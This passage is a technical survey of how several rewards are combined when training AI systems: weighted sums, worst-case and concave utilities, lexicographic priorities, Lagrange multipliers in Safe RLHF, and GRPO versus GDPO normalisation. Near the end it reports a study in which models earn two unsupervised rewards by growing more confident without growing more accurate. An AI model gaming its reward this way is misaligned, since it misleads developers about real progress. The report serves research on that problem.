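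Hu and colleagues then trained a network with one hidden unit on three tasks from SARCOS, a robotics dataset. These tasks fail the condition. Across 100,000 random weightings, the solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where the network did well on one or two tasks. The weightings missed a large central region with more balanced results, although two methods that combine gradients found points there.

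Randomising also removes the dents in the trade-off curve, because if the system picks one of two trained networks at random for each input, its average loss on each objective is a weighted average of theirs.

These results do not show whether large language models have the same problem. The proofs cover linear networks with either one hidden unit or one fewer hidden unit than there are tasks. Language models are not linear. They also sample their responses, so they can already mix two styles of answer to the same question. It is less clear whether they can learn the right mixture for every question at once.

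### Weights do not measure importance

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies, so weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on brevity don't by themselves show that correctness matters more. With these weights, A beats C by 6 to 4. If the developers keep the same weights and preferences but score brevity out of 20 instead of 10, C, which is always wrong, becomes (0, 20) and beats A by 8 to 6.

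Rewards often have unequal scales. *SAW* (2026) trains language models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. With equal weights, going from the worst correctness score to the best raises the total six times as much as fixing the format.

Results can also be insensitive to the weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, each either 0 or 1. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method, and set the weight on accuracy to 0.5, 0.334 or 0.25, splitting the rest about equally between the other two rewards. Average accuracy was 83.2, 83.2 and 83.7 per cent respectively. Halving the weight on accuracy did not lower average accuracy, and the small rise may be noise.

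Even when the rewards share a scale, how much of each objective the policy achieves depends on the shape of the Pareto front. If the front is smooth and bulges outward, and correctness has weight w and brevity 1 − w, the weighted sum selects the point where a small gain in correctness would reduce brevity by w/(1 − w) times as much. The weights set this exchange rate, and the shape of the front determines where it occurs.

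Suppose the front is a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Equal weights select about (7.1, 7.1). Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers brevity by 1.5 points and increases correctness by 1.2. Raising w from 0.9 to 1 lowers brevity by 1.1 points and increases correctness by less than 0.1.

Evenly spaced weights therefore give unevenly spaced policies. Jiang and colleagues measure how fast the selected point moves along the front as the weight changes. On the quarter circle, it moves twice as fast at w = 0.5 as at either end. Five evenly spaced points need weights of 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1, rather than steps of 0.25. When the shape of the front is unknown, their method trains policies at a few weights and uses the distances between the policies' returns to choose better weights. They report more even coverage than earlier methods on simulated control tasks and on language-model alignment.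 Rescaling a reward would change these distances, so whether policies count as evenly spaced still depends on the rewards' units.

### Choosing the weights

Developers usually choose weights by trial and error, adjusting them and retraining the agent until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this process "semi-blind", because developers see only the results of the weightings they try and may miss a much better policy. It also leaves engineers to decide trade-offs that should be decided by the people who will use the system or be responsible for it.

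Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, looked for quantities that developers could measure during training to identify good weights. They trained vision models with 19 weightings and tracked ten measures. In the best runs, the tasks' weighted gradients had similar lengths, their weighted losses were similar in size, and the gradient matrix had a low condition number. The condition number is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, and it equals 1 when the gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other.

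AutoScale uses the first 20 per cent of training to find weights that improve one of these measures. It computes new weights every 50 steps, averages the last ten sets, and keeps that average fixed for the rest of the run. The table shows the version that minimises the condition number. Each figure is the average percentage by which the shared model performs worse than separate models trained on one task each, so lower is better and a negative figure means the shared model did better.

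| Dataset | Equal weights | Best of 20 searched weightings | AutoScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScenes (driving, two tasks) | 1.14 | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| CityScapes (street scenes, three tasks) | 10.62 | −1.42 | −0.03 |
| NYUv2 (indoor scenes, three tasks) | 0.97 | −6.73 | −5.67 |

The choice of weights mattered most on CityScapes. A model trained only to label each pixel by category scored 66.7 on that task. The shared model scored 54.2 with equal weights and 66.3 with the best weights found by search. AutoScale recovered most of this gain in a single run, though its training steps took 18 to 52 per cent longer than with equal weights. One run on NuScenes takes 156 hours, so a search over 20 weightings takes more than 3,000. On CityScapes, AutoScale did not beat FAMO, a method that keeps adjusting the weights throughout training, which scored −0.92.

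Yang and colleagues tested supervised vision tasks, and their measure of success counts every task equally. Balancing the gradients corrects for differences in scale but not for differences in priority, such as safety mattering more than brevity. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) handles scale and priority separately. It divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation, measured on about 5 per cent of the training data, and then doubles the weight on the reward for covering the right topics.

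Suppose two rewards have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the first has priority. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives weights of 0.5 and 2. Doubling the first weight to reflect its priority gives 1 and 2, or one third and two thirds when scaled to sum to one. The first reward has the smaller weight, yet a typical change in it moves the total twice as much as a typical change in the second.

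This balance can drift during training. For example, once a model nearly always gets the format right, its format reward hardly varies, so a standard deviation measured at the start is out of date. *SAW* therefore recalculates the weights for every batch, using each reward's standard deviation relative to its mean.

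## Do non-linear formulas and priority rules do better than a weighted sum?

No weighted sum of correctness and brevity selects B = (4, 4), the balanced policy in the dent between A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10). A developer can select B with other rules, such as judging each policy by its lowest score, giving less credit for each extra point on an objective, or setting priorities and minimum levels. Gradient methods can use all of these rules in some form, but each has problems that a weighted sum avoids.

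### Judging a policy by its worst objective

Tchebycheff scalarisation scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. Let zᵢ be the ideal value for objective i, usually the best score that any policy reaches on it, or slightly more. The score is

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ),

and the policy with the lowest score wins. In the running example, the ideal is (10, 10). With weights of 0.5, A's weighted shortfalls are 0 and 5, B's are 3 and 3, and C's are 5 and 0. B therefore wins by 3 to 5. It stays the best policy for any weight on correctness between 0.375 and 0.625.

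*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates a general theorem from 1983. A policy has the lowest Tchebycheff score under some weights exactly when no other policy beats it on every objective. Setting each weight inversely proportional to the policy's shortfall on that objective gives such weights, because it makes all the policy's weighted shortfalls equal. A rival could then score lower only by beating the policy on every objective.

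The theorem covers policies in dents, but it guarantees only the weaker standard of optimality. With weights of 0.4 on correctness and 0.6 on brevity, B and a policy with returns (3, 4) both score 3.6, although B dominates the other policy. If only one policy has the lowest score, that policy is Pareto optimal.

Tchebycheff weights are also easier to interpret. Under mild conditions, the weighted shortfalls are equal at the best solution, so doubling one objective's weight relative to another's halves its relative shortfall. If the front is a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10), weights in the ratio 2:1 select (8, 6), with shortfalls of 2 and 4. A weighted sum with the same weights selects about (8.9, 4.5). The units of each reward still matter, as they do for a weighted sum.

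### Training on a maximum

The maximum depends only on the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, so each update uses only that objective's gradient. With the conflicting gradients used earlier, g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1), while the first reward has the larger weighted shortfall, each update raises it by 1 per unit of step size and lowers the second by 2. Once the second reward has the larger shortfall, each update raises it by 5 and lowers the first by 2, so training can zigzag between the two objectives.

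When the shortfalls are equal, the maximum has a kink and no gradient, which slows training. Lin and colleagues note that for convex losses, getting within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/ε² steps if the function has kinks and 1/ε if it is smooth. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps compared with 100.

Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

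μ log Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)/μ)

The constant μ controls the smoothing. The update now multiplies each objective's gradient by wᵢ and by a share that grows with the objective's weighted shortfall. If two objectives have weighted shortfalls of 3 and 2, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27 for μ = 1, and 0.52 and 0.48 for μ = 10. For μ = 0.1, the objective with the larger shortfall gets a share of nearly 1.

Each step is therefore a step on a weighted sum, with weights determined by the current losses. Computing these weights takes no extra backward passes. The updates also follow the gradient of a single function, so the usual guarantees for gradient descent still apply.

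Too much smoothing brings back the weakness of the weighted sum. With equal weights and μ = 1, B scores 3.7 and A and C score 5.0, so B's lower score wins. With μ = 10, B scores 9.93 and loses to A and C, which score 9.74. Lin and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal solution is best for some weights if μ is small enough and the front is smooth enough. With positive weights, the best solution is always Pareto optimal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) applies the smooth formula to reinforcement learning and reports a similar advantage over the original formula.

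These theorems concern the best solution, which gradient descent may not reach. For a deep network, the only guarantee is that training can settle at a point where some weighted average of the gradients is zero.

Lin and colleagues tested both formulas on supervised tasks. The table shows the average percentage improvement over separate models trained on one task each. NYUv2 is the indoor-scene dataset from the AutoScale tests, and QM9 has eleven tasks on properties of molecules. The DB-MTL method adapts the update using separate gradients.

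| Method | NYUv2 | QM9 | Relative running time, QM9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.88 | −146.3 | 1.00 |
| Tchebycheff | −5.67 | −252.2 | 1.00 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | +8.54 | −58.1 | 1.00 |
| DB-MTL | +8.91 | −58.1 | 4.56 |

Smoothing clearly helped, because the original formula did worse than equal weights on both datasets and the smooth one did much better. It is less clear that the smooth formula beats a well-chosen weighted sum. Equal weights are a weak baseline, since Yang and colleagues gained 7.7 points on NYUv2 just by searching for better weights. Lin and colleagues also divided each loss by its value after the second pass through the data, which may account for part of the gain.

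### Giving less credit for each extra point

A concave utility, such as √correctness + √brevity, rewards balance more gently because each further point on an objective adds less than the one before. This formula gives B a score of 4 and A and C about 3.2 each.

If developers apply this utility to average returns, the weight on each gradient is the utility's slope at the current average. When correctness averages 9 and brevity averages 1, the slopes are 1/6 and 1/2, so brevity gets three times the weight. The slope grows without limit as a return approaches zero, which can make updates unstable.

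The most extreme case is min(r₁, r₂), which counts only the lower reward. When the two rewards have the same ideal value, it ranks policies exactly as equal-weight Tchebycheff scalarisation does.

### Utility of the average or average utility

With a non-linear formula, it matters whether developers average the rewards before or after applying it. Suppose developers use the utility min(r₁, r₂) to compare B with the coin toss between A and C. Every answer from B scores exactly (4, 4), with partial credit for correctness.

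| Policy | Utility of the average return | Average utility of single answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss beats B if we average the scores before applying the formula, but each of its possible answers has a utility of 0. A weighted sum avoids this ambiguity because it gives the same result in either order.

Whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging depends on who bears the results. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that may cure a patient but has side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome, so the average utility is appropriate. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the utility of the average when the user benefits from many runs of the same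 policy. A company might judge its assistant's total computing bill that way, while a person who asks one question sees only one answer. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that a concave utility of the average promotes balance only in the averages, not necessarily within each run.

In tasks with several steps, developers can instead apply the utility to each step's reward and add up the results. If an agent earns (4, 0) on one step and (0, 4) on the next, its total is (4, 4), which has a utility of 4. Applying the utility step by step gives 0 + 0 = 0. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) considers this version suitable when a combination of rewards matters at each moment, for example when developers want to penalise a dangerous state even if later steps make up for it.

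### What the order means for training

Average utility is easy to optimise when the assistant gives one response per question. Developers compute the utility of each sampled response and use it as the reward in an ordinary policy-gradient method. The method never differentiates the reward, so it works even though min(r₁, r₂) has a kink.

However, the reward may give the assistant nothing to learn from. If the assistant produces only long, correct answers and short, wrong ones, every response has a utility of 0. Every advantage is therefore 0, and so is the update, even though the separate rewards for correctness and brevity both vary.

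OpenAI used a non-linear reward of this kind for safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes scoring each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness. A response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward however helpful it is, and an unhelpful response gets little even if it is safe. Multiplying the two scores produces both results. Under an equal-weight sum, a fully helpful but unsafe response would get as much reward as a safe response that gave no help. A length reward that developers give only for correct answers works the same way.

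Average utility is hard to optimise with value learning in tasks with many steps. Methods such as Q-learning estimate how much reward will follow each action. They rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the immediate reward and the value of what follows, but a non-linear utility does not split this way. Suppose the agent can earn either (4, 0) or (0, 4) on its last step. Under min(r₁, r₂), it should choose (0, 4) if it has already earned (4, 0), and (4, 0) if it has already earned (0, 4). The best action depends on past rewards, so a value estimate based only on the current situation is not enough.

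Policy-gradient methods can deal with this by scoring the whole episode. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes one such method, Expected Utility Policy Gradient, which adds the rewards already earned to those still to come before applying the utility function.

The utility of the average is harder to optimise with policy gradients. The correct update multiplies each objective's gradient by the utility's slope at the true average return, which developers have to estimate from samples. For example, if the utility is log r₁ + log r₂, the slope for each objective is 1 divided by its average return. If the true average is 5 and the estimates are 4 and 6 equally often, the estimates are right on average, but the estimated slope averages about 0.208 instead of 0.2. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient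 Based Algorithm* (2021) points out that the standard estimator is therefore not directly unbiased for such utilities.

Larger batches reduce this bias but require more samples. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines estimates from batches of different sizes to get the low bias of a large batch with far fewer samples on average. The number of samples this method needs for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², which matches the best rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. In theory, this removes most of the extra sampling that a concave utility of the average would otherwise require.

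### A test of concave utilities

*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) tested four non-linear formulas on small grid worlds. Each agent received a performance reward for its task and an alignment reward that penalised side effects. In one world, an agent carrying two bottles could drop one, which then broke permanently. In a second version, the agent could pick dropped bottles up again. The other two worlds penalised the agent for pushing a box against walls or leaving doors open.

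The agents learned a separate value estimate for each reward, transformed each estimate and added the results. SFELLA, the formula that did best overall, turns a gain x into ln(x + 1) and a loss x into 1 − e^(−x), so a gain of 3 becomes 1.4 and a loss of 3 (x = −3) becomes −19. Smith and colleagues compared the formulas with a threshold rule, which first brings the alignment reward up to a set level and then maximises performance.

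They ran nine versions of each world, one with the original rewards and eight with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. The final score combined both rewards, counting one unit of alignment as 10 to 50 units of performance. The best new formula and the threshold rule differed very little after training, so the table shows average scores during training. Higher scores are better.

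| World and scaling | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles, original rewards | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Breakable bottles, performance × 100 | 5.38 | 2.04 |
| Breakable bottles, alignment × 100 | −4.33 | −0.21 |
| Doors, original rewards | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Box pushing, original rewards | 11.06 | 10.91 |
| Box pushing, alignment × 100 | 2.97 | 10.67 |

SFELLA scored higher in 23 of the 36 combinations of world and scaling, often by a small margin. It did well when Smith and colleagues rescaled performance, but less well when they rescaled alignment. Another formula applies 1 − e^(−x) to gains as well as losses, and its score on breakable bottles fell from 4.61 to −16.27 when they multiplied performance by 100. The choice of units matters even more with exponentials than in a weighted sum.

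The experiment suggests that a concave formula can reduce mistakes during learning when developers do not know where to set a threshold. It does not show that concave formulas do better than weighted sums, because Smith and colleagues did not test a weighted sum.

### Strict priorities and thresholds

A lexicographic order extends trumping to any number of objectives. An objective affects the choice only when all higher-priority objectives tie. If correctness comes first, brevity matters only in the choice between A+ = (10, 1) and A, which tie on correctness. Such a rule suits objectives that nothing should outweigh, such as obeying a shutdown instruction. But exact ties are rare when returns are averages of noisy samples, so the lower objectives may have almost no influence.

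A threshold lets lower priorities affect more choices. Suppose correctness counts only up to 4. A and B then tie at 4, C has 0, and brevity breaks the tie in favour of B. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) traces thresholded priorities in reinforcement learning to 1998 work by Gábor and colleagues. Wray and colleagues later let the order of priorities vary with the situation and let the agent give up a specified amount of a higher objective to improve a lower one.

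The ranking of policies changes abruptly at the threshold. A policy with returns (4, 0) beats one with (3.9, 10), although the second is almost as correct and its outputs are far shorter. Above the threshold, extra correctness doesn't raise the score, so its gradient is zero. Developers also need to know which levels of correctness are achievable before they choose a threshold.

Some rewards called "lexicographic" do not enforce the priority order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. An idea that meets all five primary items scores 5, while an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones scores 7. The formula gives a denser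 signal early in training, but it can give a higher reward to an idea that meets fewer primary items.

### Why one continuous number cannot express strict priority

Suppose a continuous function u gave every pair of returns a number, and these numbers ranked the pairs in lexicographic order, with correctness first. Continuity means that u changes only slightly when the returns change slightly.

1. For any ε above 0, (5 + ε, 0) ranks above (5, 10), because it is more correct. So u(5 + ε, 0) > u(5, 10).
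2. As ε shrinks to zero, (5 + ε, 0) approaches (5, 0). By continuity, u(5, 0) must be at least u(5, 10).
3. But (5, 10) ranks above (5, 0), because they tie on correctness and (5, 10) is shorter. So u(5, 10) > u(5, 0), which is a contradiction.

The argument holds only if correctness varies continuously. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × correctness + brevity gives the lexicographic order, because no gain in brevity can make up for losing one point of correctness. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* uses a similar idea, compressing the lower-priority value so that whether an action is permitted always takes precedence.

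Average returns need not be whole numbers, even if every individual score is. Under the same formula, an average of (5, 0) scores 55 and an average of (4.9, 10) scores 63.9, so brevity again outweighs correctness. In a finite task, a large enough weight on correctness selects the lexicographic winner, because the set of achievable returns has finitely many corners. But the weight needed depends on the gaps between corners, which developers seldom know, and a very large weight leaves brevity with little effect on a noisy update.

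### How practical algorithms enforce priorities

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways to train with priorities. One learns a separate value estimate for each objective. The agent keeps every action whose value on the first objective is within a tolerance τ of the best, then filters the remaining actions by the second objective, and so on. For example, if correctness ranks above brevity and three actions have correctness values of 10, 9.95 and 4, a tolerance of 0.1 leaves the first two, and the agent chooses between them by brevity.

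Small tolerances can add up over many steps. Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. If τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10 points. Their proof of exact lexicographic optimality assumes a tolerance smaller than the smallest gap between action values, and developers generally cannot know that gap in advance.

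The other approach uses policy gradients to improve the first objective quickly and the second more slowly, while requiring the first to stay within τ of the level it has reached. If the first objective falls further than that, a multiplier λ increases its weight. Each update follows a weighted sum of the two gradients, with weight β₁ + λβ₂ on the first and β₂ on the second, where β₁ and β₂ are learning rates. The method enforces a priority in the long run by changing the weights on a linear sum.

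Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on three simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. On a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction, their value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. Their two policy-gradient agents earned the most reward there and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods. On a busy road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a random driver, yet the agents learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but a developer who put safety first might prefer the agent to stop.

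Strict priority can also keep an agent from finishing its task. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) ranks actions first by how many rule violations they lead to and later by reward. It also offers a variant that ranks reaching the goal higher, so that an agent that can reach the goal looks for the most compliant way to do so.

### Limits and the Lagrange multiplier

Instead of ranking objectives, a developer can maximise one and set a limit on another. Suppose the assistant should be as brief as possible while its average correctness is at least 4. The usual method trains on

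brevity + λ(correctness − 4),

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number of zero or more. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(4 − average correctness)).

Here α is a step size. The multiplier rises while correctness is below the limit and falls while it is above. Since the term −4λ is the same for every policy, each policy update is ordinary linear scalarisation with a weight of λ on correctness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a language model by subtracting the multiplier times the safety cost from the reward and then running a PPO update on the result.

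The method therefore has the same problem with dents as the weighted sum. If the assistant has to use A, B or C without mixing them, B is the best policy that meets the limit, but the method can't select it with any multiplier, just as the weighted sum can't with any fixed weights.

Training may alternate between A and C instead. With α = 0.1, λ rises by 0.4 after each round with C and falls by 0.6 after each round with A. These changes balance if training spends 40 per cent of rounds on A, which gives average returns of (4, 6). The average meets the limit, but training may end on C, which does not. An assistant that can mix A and C for each question could achieve (4, 6) with one policy, although the multiplier alone would not make training settle on that policy.

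### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a multiplier to Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Raters compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues used these data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, in which a cost of 0 separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

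Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of 0 or less. Since that is hard to guarantee, they limited the average cost instead. The average can meet the limit even when some responses fail seriously. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average 0. In the second and third rounds of training, they tightened the limit to −3.

The update divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harmlessness has a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The weights are equal when λ is 1, and harmlessness gets three quarters of the weight when λ is 3.

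Human raters found that the share of harmful responses on the evaluation set fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent over three rounds. They also found the final model more helpful than the original. Each round brought new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had exposed failures, so the multiplier was not the only change.

A comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained models with harm weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The low and high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. If the multiplier settles, however, training ends with a fixed weight, so a finer search over weights might have found a similar model. A more certain benefit is that developers can specify an acceptable level of harm and have the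 weight adjusted during training.

### Constrained training since 2025

Recent papers try to give this method firmer guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two algorithms converge to a global optimum without first fitting a reward model.

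A model that satisfies its harmlessness constraints at the end of training may still violate them earlier in training. Some methods collect human feedback on randomly altered versions of the policy, which may be unsafe even if the main policy is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability.

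*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds multipliers to GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. The policy update again optimises a linear combination of reward and constraint signals, and a separate update adjusts the multipliers.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found two ways this combination can fail. He studied models that respond to images and text, with one limit on harmful assistance and another on unnecessary refusals. The first problem is that a scorer may rank responses well but get their average wrong, and the multiplier depends on the average. If the true rate of harm is 4 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent and the scorer reports 8 per cent, the multiplier keeps rising even though the model already meets the limit.

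The other problem is that GRPO normally standardises rewards, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose a group consists of two equally helpful responses, one with a harm cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 1. After the penalty, their rewards differ by the multiplier λ. Standardising turns them into +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.1 or 100, so λ has no effect on the update.

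*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models, standardises reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier, so the multiplier's size still affects the update. Han's fix also keeps the multiplier in the advantage, and corrects the scorer's average using training responses labelled by a judge. With the uncorrected scorer, the refusal multiplier kept climbing. After the correction, it stayed near zero and the harm multiplier settled.

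## What happens when a language model is trained on several rewards at once?

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, and the standard method rescales the total reward before each update. Han found that this rescaling can cancel a Lagrange multiplier. It can also cancel ordinary weights, and a response that meets two objectives may count no more than one that meets a single objective.

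### Which rewards developers use

A model that learns to reason usually gets a reward for reaching the right answer, and often further rewards for length, format or safety. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually add up these rewards and train on the total with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It also reports that DeepSeek used three kinds of reward for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025: a rule-based check of the outcome, a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language.

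Some totals have many parts. To train models that write code, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, added seven rewards with these weights:

| What the reward checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| The program passes every test | 0.60 |
| Its structure resembles a reference solution | 0.30 |
| It runs without errors | 0.25 |
| It passes every test and runs faster than the reference | 0.20 |
| The response has the right format | 0.05 |
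| The syntax is valid | 0.05 |
| The program compiles | 0.05 |

Several of these rewards overlap. A program cannot pass the tests unless it runs, and it cannot run unless it compiles. A program that runs but fails a test therefore earns 0.35 from syntax, compiling and running. Passing every test raises this to 0.95.

Not every developer adds the rewards: OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies them.

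### GRPO step by step

Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a short one. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. The experiments below mostly use groups of 4 to 16.
2. The method adds up each response's rewards, with any weights, to give a total R.
3. It subtracts the group's mean total.
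4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals vary.

The result is

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If all the totals in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. Each token in a response gets that response's advantage, and the update then applies PPO's clipping rule. GRPO uses the group's mean as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second model that PPO normally trains to estimate one.

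Suppose a group has four responses: one correct and short, one correct and long, one wrong and short, and one wrong and long. Their total rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.82. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. The long correct answer and the short wrong one get the same advantage because they have the same total, and no later step can distinguish them.

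### How different results get the same advantage

The division in step 4 loses something else. Liu and colleagues show this with groups of two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.5/0.71 = −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures divide by one less than the number of responses when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by the full number gives −1 and +1, as in Han's example.)

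The better response met one more objective than the other response in the first group and two more in the second. GRPO reinforces the better response equally in both groups, although Liu and colleagues argue that it should be reinforced more strongly in the second.

Their remedy, also called GDPO, normalises each reward separately and adds the results afterwards:

advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (standard deviation of r₁) + the same term for each other reward.

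A reward that doesn't vary within the group contributes zero. The method then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions, so they don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this rescaling, some training runs failed to converge.

The table compares the two methods with a third, which subtracts the mean but skips the division. The GDPO figures leave out the final rescaling.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
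|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

With two responses, skipping the division restores the difference as well as GDPO does. The methods give different results in larger groups. Suppose one of four responses is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and one is long and wrong. The first three have the same total reward, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives the correct response 0.63 and the short ones 0.37, because only one response was correct and two were short.

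GDPO therefore breaks the tie in favour of the rarer quality, which need not be the more important one. If two responses were correct but long and only one was short but wrong, the wrong answer would get 0.63 and the correct ones 0.37 each. Within each group, GDPO is still a weighted sum of the rewards, with each weight divided by that reward's standard deviation, so the relative weight of correctness and brevity changes from question to question.

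Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from a group in which all the totals are equal, but in their example this is true only if the two rewards have different weights. The example has three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so their formula gives zero for all three responses.

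### Tool calling

All the experiments in this section used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the models that leading developers release. The arithmetic above holds for models of any size, but the performance gains may not.

Liu and colleagues first trained two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four responses per question. They used the same format and correctness rewards as *SAW*. The correctness reward depended on whether the model chose the right tools, parameter names and values. They trained each model five times with each method, for 100 steps each time. The table shows average results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

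| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, though training with either method made a much larger difference than the choice between them. The variant without the division was nearly as accurate as GRPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable training.

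Another possible explanation is the scale of the rewards. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. Dividing by the standard deviation still gives a group whose responses differ only in format about as much influence as one whose responses differ in correctness. Without the division, the updates come mainly from correctness. The failure is probably not general, since Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 used the same variant.

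In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of one reward dominating another because of its scale. They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics without an answer key. One reward measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed with each other, and the other measured how confident the model was in each token. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

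Normalising the rewards separately reduced the imbalance, but the model still degenerated after about 240 steps. A model can earn both rewards by becoming more certain, whether or not it becomes more accurate. Training stayed stable for the full 340 steps when Joarder and colleagues added a penalty on the 2 per cent of tokens that contributed most to the loss of randomness.

### Mathematics with a length limit

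In the tool-calling task, the two rewards can rise together. A length limit is more likely to conflict with correctness, because difficult problems often need long solutions.

Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems for 500 steps, sampling 16 responses to each problem. One reward was 1 if the answer was correct, and the other was 1 if the response was at most 4,000 tokens long. They tested the models on five sets of problems, sampling 16 answers to each problem and allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult American competition.

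| Model | Measure (%) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
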